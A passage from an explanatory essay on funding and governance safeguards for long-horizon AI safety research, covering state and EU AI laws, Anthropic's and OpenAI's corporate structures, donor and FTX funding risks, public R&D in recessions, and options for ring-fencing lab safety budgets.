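New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Earlier drafts required outside audits, which would have given independent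 evaluators steadier work, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

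| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
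| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Rule on safety staff or budgets | None | None | "Appropriate" resources, with no figure |

The figures for the New York fines come from the bill tracker BillTrack50. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made $1 million in sales about every eight minutes. At that rate, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion, enough to change a budget decision.

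The European code also comes closest to protecting a team. Companies that sign it agree to have their boards oversee whether the people responsible for managing severe risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. But "appropriate" is vague, and a company could easily argue that the rule covers only the people who test this year's model, not those who study models that don't exist yet.

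New York could eventually go further, because its RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services write detailed rules. Since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer and employ enough qualified security staff for the risks they face. It isn't clear whether the act would allow a similar rule for AI safety staff. The act already makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them, a little like the levy that once supported Bell Labs, but the money goes to regulators rather than researchers.

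The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Congress hadn't passed a standard of its own by early December 2026, but members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to keep the staff who prepare the evidence for that approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

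Liability is the most promising of these for long-horizon research, because a company that expects to pay for a future disaster has a reason to study how to prevent one. But the incentive is weak for the largest disasters, as it is with nuclear plants.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

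Public benefit corporation status lets directors spend money on safety but hardly obliges them to. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this status differs from that of an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides the price.

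Directors could also use this freedom to cut safety research. If Anthropic's directors halved its interpretability research in a bad year, they could argue that humanity benefits more if the company survives. Under Delaware law, members of the public can't sue over how directors strike the balance. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can, and courts give directors a lot of room. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

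Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to the filing, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. That majority depends on a seat the trust doesn't fully control. Ortutay reports that the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself, and that other shareholders, including the founders, choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

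The trustees have no say in ordinary budgets. Gadinis says that if they dislike a cut, they have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and may not be able to remove enough of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a way to get the right balance at "key junctures", but a decision to move some chips from safety experiments to serving customers would probably never look like a key juncture.

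Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and its members' backgrounds support that view. In October the trustees were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty.

Anthropic's founders have more power than the trust for now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. They keep this control even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and lose it only after that company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

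Investors who trade quickly can't vote out Anthropic's managers for missing a profit forecast, so managers can protect long-horizon research if they want to. But those investors can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it harder to keep staff. The founders' vote also protects safety research only as long as the founders want it to.

Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the board of OpenAI's business, in which the Foundation initially held a stake of about 26%. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

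On paper that is a stronger duty than Anthropic's, and public officials can enforce it. But it was written for decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model, and it's far from clear that the size of a research budget counts as a safety question. The two boards also had almost the same members at the time of the reorganisation, so the foundation is less likely to overrule the business. The agreement didn't stop OpenAI from closing its Mission Alignment team four months later.

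### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's commercial argument for safety is that businesses will pay more for a model they can trust. This is surely partly right, since a business can switch to another provider if its AI agent misbehaves.

But a customer can judge only the product it uses. It will notice fewer mistakes or better protection against hackers long before it notices whether the developer has a good interpretability team. So customer demand mostly protects work on user safeguards, testing and monitoring. It is also hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success comes from a reputation for safety, because its models are among the most capable, particularly at writing software.

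A company can also lose customers over its safety commitments. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still fighting over the label in court. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Kreps sees a similar danger in Chinese models that answer almost any question, because competing with them could tempt American companies to loosen their own limits.

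Insurers can sometimes give companies a financial reason to improve safety when customers can't, by charging higher premiums to factories with many injuries. This may not work for the worst AI accidents. Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe. If insurers won't cover a risk, they can't reward a company with lower premiums for doing more research on it.

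### Donors with AI shares

Outside funding is the main alternative for work that customers won't pay for. The largest private funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

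Much more funding could follow. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. Neither commitment is specifically for safety research. The OpenAI Foundation's first commitment, of $25 billion, covers work on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

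All this wealth rises and falls with AI share prices. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% of its wealth each year, or $500 million. If the shares fall by 60%, the same 5% comes to $200 million, just when researchers leaving the labs are looking for grants. The foundation could keep giving $500 million a year, but its remaining $4 billion would run out in eight years if the shares didn't recover.

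If it had sold half its shares before the crash and kept the proceeds in safe bonds, it would have $7 billion and could give $350 million. But selling early gives up gains if the boom continues. A donor who sold most of their AI shares in 2023 would have had far less to give by 2026. Founders may also hesitate to sell a lot of stock at once, in case investors take it as a sign of trouble.

### The collapse of FTX

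Safety researchers have already lost a major donor suddenly. In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to all its causes, of which AI safety was one of the main ones. On 10 November the fund's entire staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

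Some groups had already hired people or signed leases, counting on those grants. Others worried about money they had already received, because the people running a bankruptcy can try to recover earlier payments for creditors. FTX's new managers investigated $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million grant. Employees whose team is cut don't usually risk losing salary they have already been paid.

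Open Philanthropy couldn't easily fill the gap. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, but paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how much it could afford. Its main donor, whose fortune came from Facebook, also became much poorer in 2022, when shares in Meta, as the company was by then called, fell by almost two-thirds. The two largest funders had made their fortunes in different businesses, but both got into difficulty in the same year.

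Safety research recovered fairly quickly and then grew, which seems encouraging. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and investors began pouring money into AI companies, which hired many safety researchers. A crash in AI shares would be harder on the field, because the labs and the donors would be short of money together. FTX is therefore a good guide to what happens when one donor disappears, but probably too optimistic about what would happen if most of the field's money came under pressure at once. (FTX had itself bought a large stake in Anthropic, which its bankruptcy managers sold for about $1.3 billion in 2024 to repay creditors.)

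### Public money in recessions

Governments get their money from taxes, so a fall in AI shares affects them much less, at least if it doesn't cause a recession. Even in a recession, their research budgets hold up better than one might expect. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) covers public R&D spending in 29 mostly rich countries from 1995 to 2019.

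Over the whole period, when a country's economy grew one percentage point faster, government-funded R&D grew about 0.4 points faster. That is less than half the figure Sedgley and colleagues found for business R&D. In recessions, however, public R&D on average did not rise and fall with the economy.

Countries in the top ten of a global innovation ranking, including the United States and Britain, did better still. In these countries, government-funded R&D tended to grow about half a point faster for each extra percentage point of economic decline in a recession, or about two points faster in a 4% contraction.

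Pellens and colleagues give two reasons why public research is steadier. Governments may spend more to support the economy, and they find it hard to dismiss researchers at public universities and institutes. Government finances also matter, since public R&D grew more slowly after years with larger budget deficits. Spain and Greece made severe cuts after the 2008 crisis, while Germany expanded its programmes.

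The result for the leading countries needs some caution because the ranking dates from 2020, after the period of the study. Some countries may have become leaders partly because they kept spending through earlier recessions. The study also covers all public R&D, from medicine to weapons, and a government can protect its total research budget and still lose interest in AI safety. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 after a change of administration, not because of a recession.

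Public funding for long-horizon safety research is also small. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers, some of it from companies, including Anthropic. The imaginary team of 50 people and 10,000 chips described earlier would cost $225 million a year, more than ten times as much. Governments could keep some researchers employed in a downturn, but they would have to spend far more to replace a large lab's programme.

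### Four ways to ring-fence money

A lab could instead ring-fence part of its own budget by committing money or computing power to one purpose and preventing its use for any other.

The simplest design is to reserve a fixed share of a lab's computing budget for long-horizon safety research. A lab that spends $20 billion a year on computing could reserve 5%, or $1 billion. In a boom, it would give up whatever it could have earned by using those chips for something else. The main objection is that the reserved amount falls with the budget, as Bell Labs found when it depended on a percentage of Lucent's revenue. If the lab's computing budget fell to $12 billion, the safety share would fall to $600 million. The lab could add a floor, such as a rule that the amount can never drop by more than a fifth in one year. It would then have to spend $800 million, or nearly 7% of the smaller budget.

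A promise of a fixed amount has the opposite problem of mattering less as the company grows, as OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team showed. Both kinds of promise also need a careful definition of safety research, because otherwise a lab under pressure could count its release testing towards the 5% and cut interpretability anyway.

An endowment costs far more at the start but is harder to cut later. At a payout of 4% a year, the $225 million team would need an endowment of about $5.6 billion, which is huge for a research group but only about 4% of the cash Anthropic had in October 2026. A separate foundation would have to own the money, or the lab's creditors might be able to claim it. The foundation should also hold assets other than the lab's shares. If the share price halves, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has to sell twice as many shares to give away the same amount.

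An endowment could keep protecting a team after its work has stopped being useful. *Less is More* found that companies with plenty of cash and few good projects tend to waste research money, and an endowed laboratory that was doing badly would be hard to close. An endowment also can't guarantee access to new models, so the AI lab would still have some power over the team.

Multi-year contracts can slow cuts but not prevent them. Suppose a lab spends $90 million a year on three-year research contracts, and a third of them come up for renewal each year. If it stops signing new ones, spending falls to $60 million in the first year, $30 million in the second and nothing in the third. This gives researchers time to find other funding and managers time to change their minds. But the lab loses flexibility, because it has to keep paying for projects that no longer look promising. If it runs short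 of cash, it will also have to cut more deeply elsewhere, perhaps from safety staff without such contracts. An American company in bankruptcy can usually get out of contracts like these.

Public reporting is the cheapest option. Each year, a lab could publish how many people and how much computing power it devotes to long-horizon safety research, separately from testing and safeguards. Compiling the figures might take a few employees. Gadinis expects listed companies to disclose more anyway, partly to gain investors' trust. A company that published false figures might also break the ban in California's SB 53 on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

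Publishing figures would not stop a company from cutting safety research. Companies would also define safety research in whatever way made them look best, unless a regulator set a common definition. But employees, donors and governments could at least use the figures to object to a cut they might otherwise miss, while the team still existed.

Someone other than the lab's managers has to enforce the first three designs. Otherwise, the managers can cancel the promise in the year it starts to matter. At Anthropic, the trustees are the natural candidates, and the company could let them veto any cut below an agreed floor. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the trustees already have this power (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees' position also may not be permanent. When Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough majority of stockholders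 could change its terms without the trustees' consent, though the required majority was due to grow over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*).
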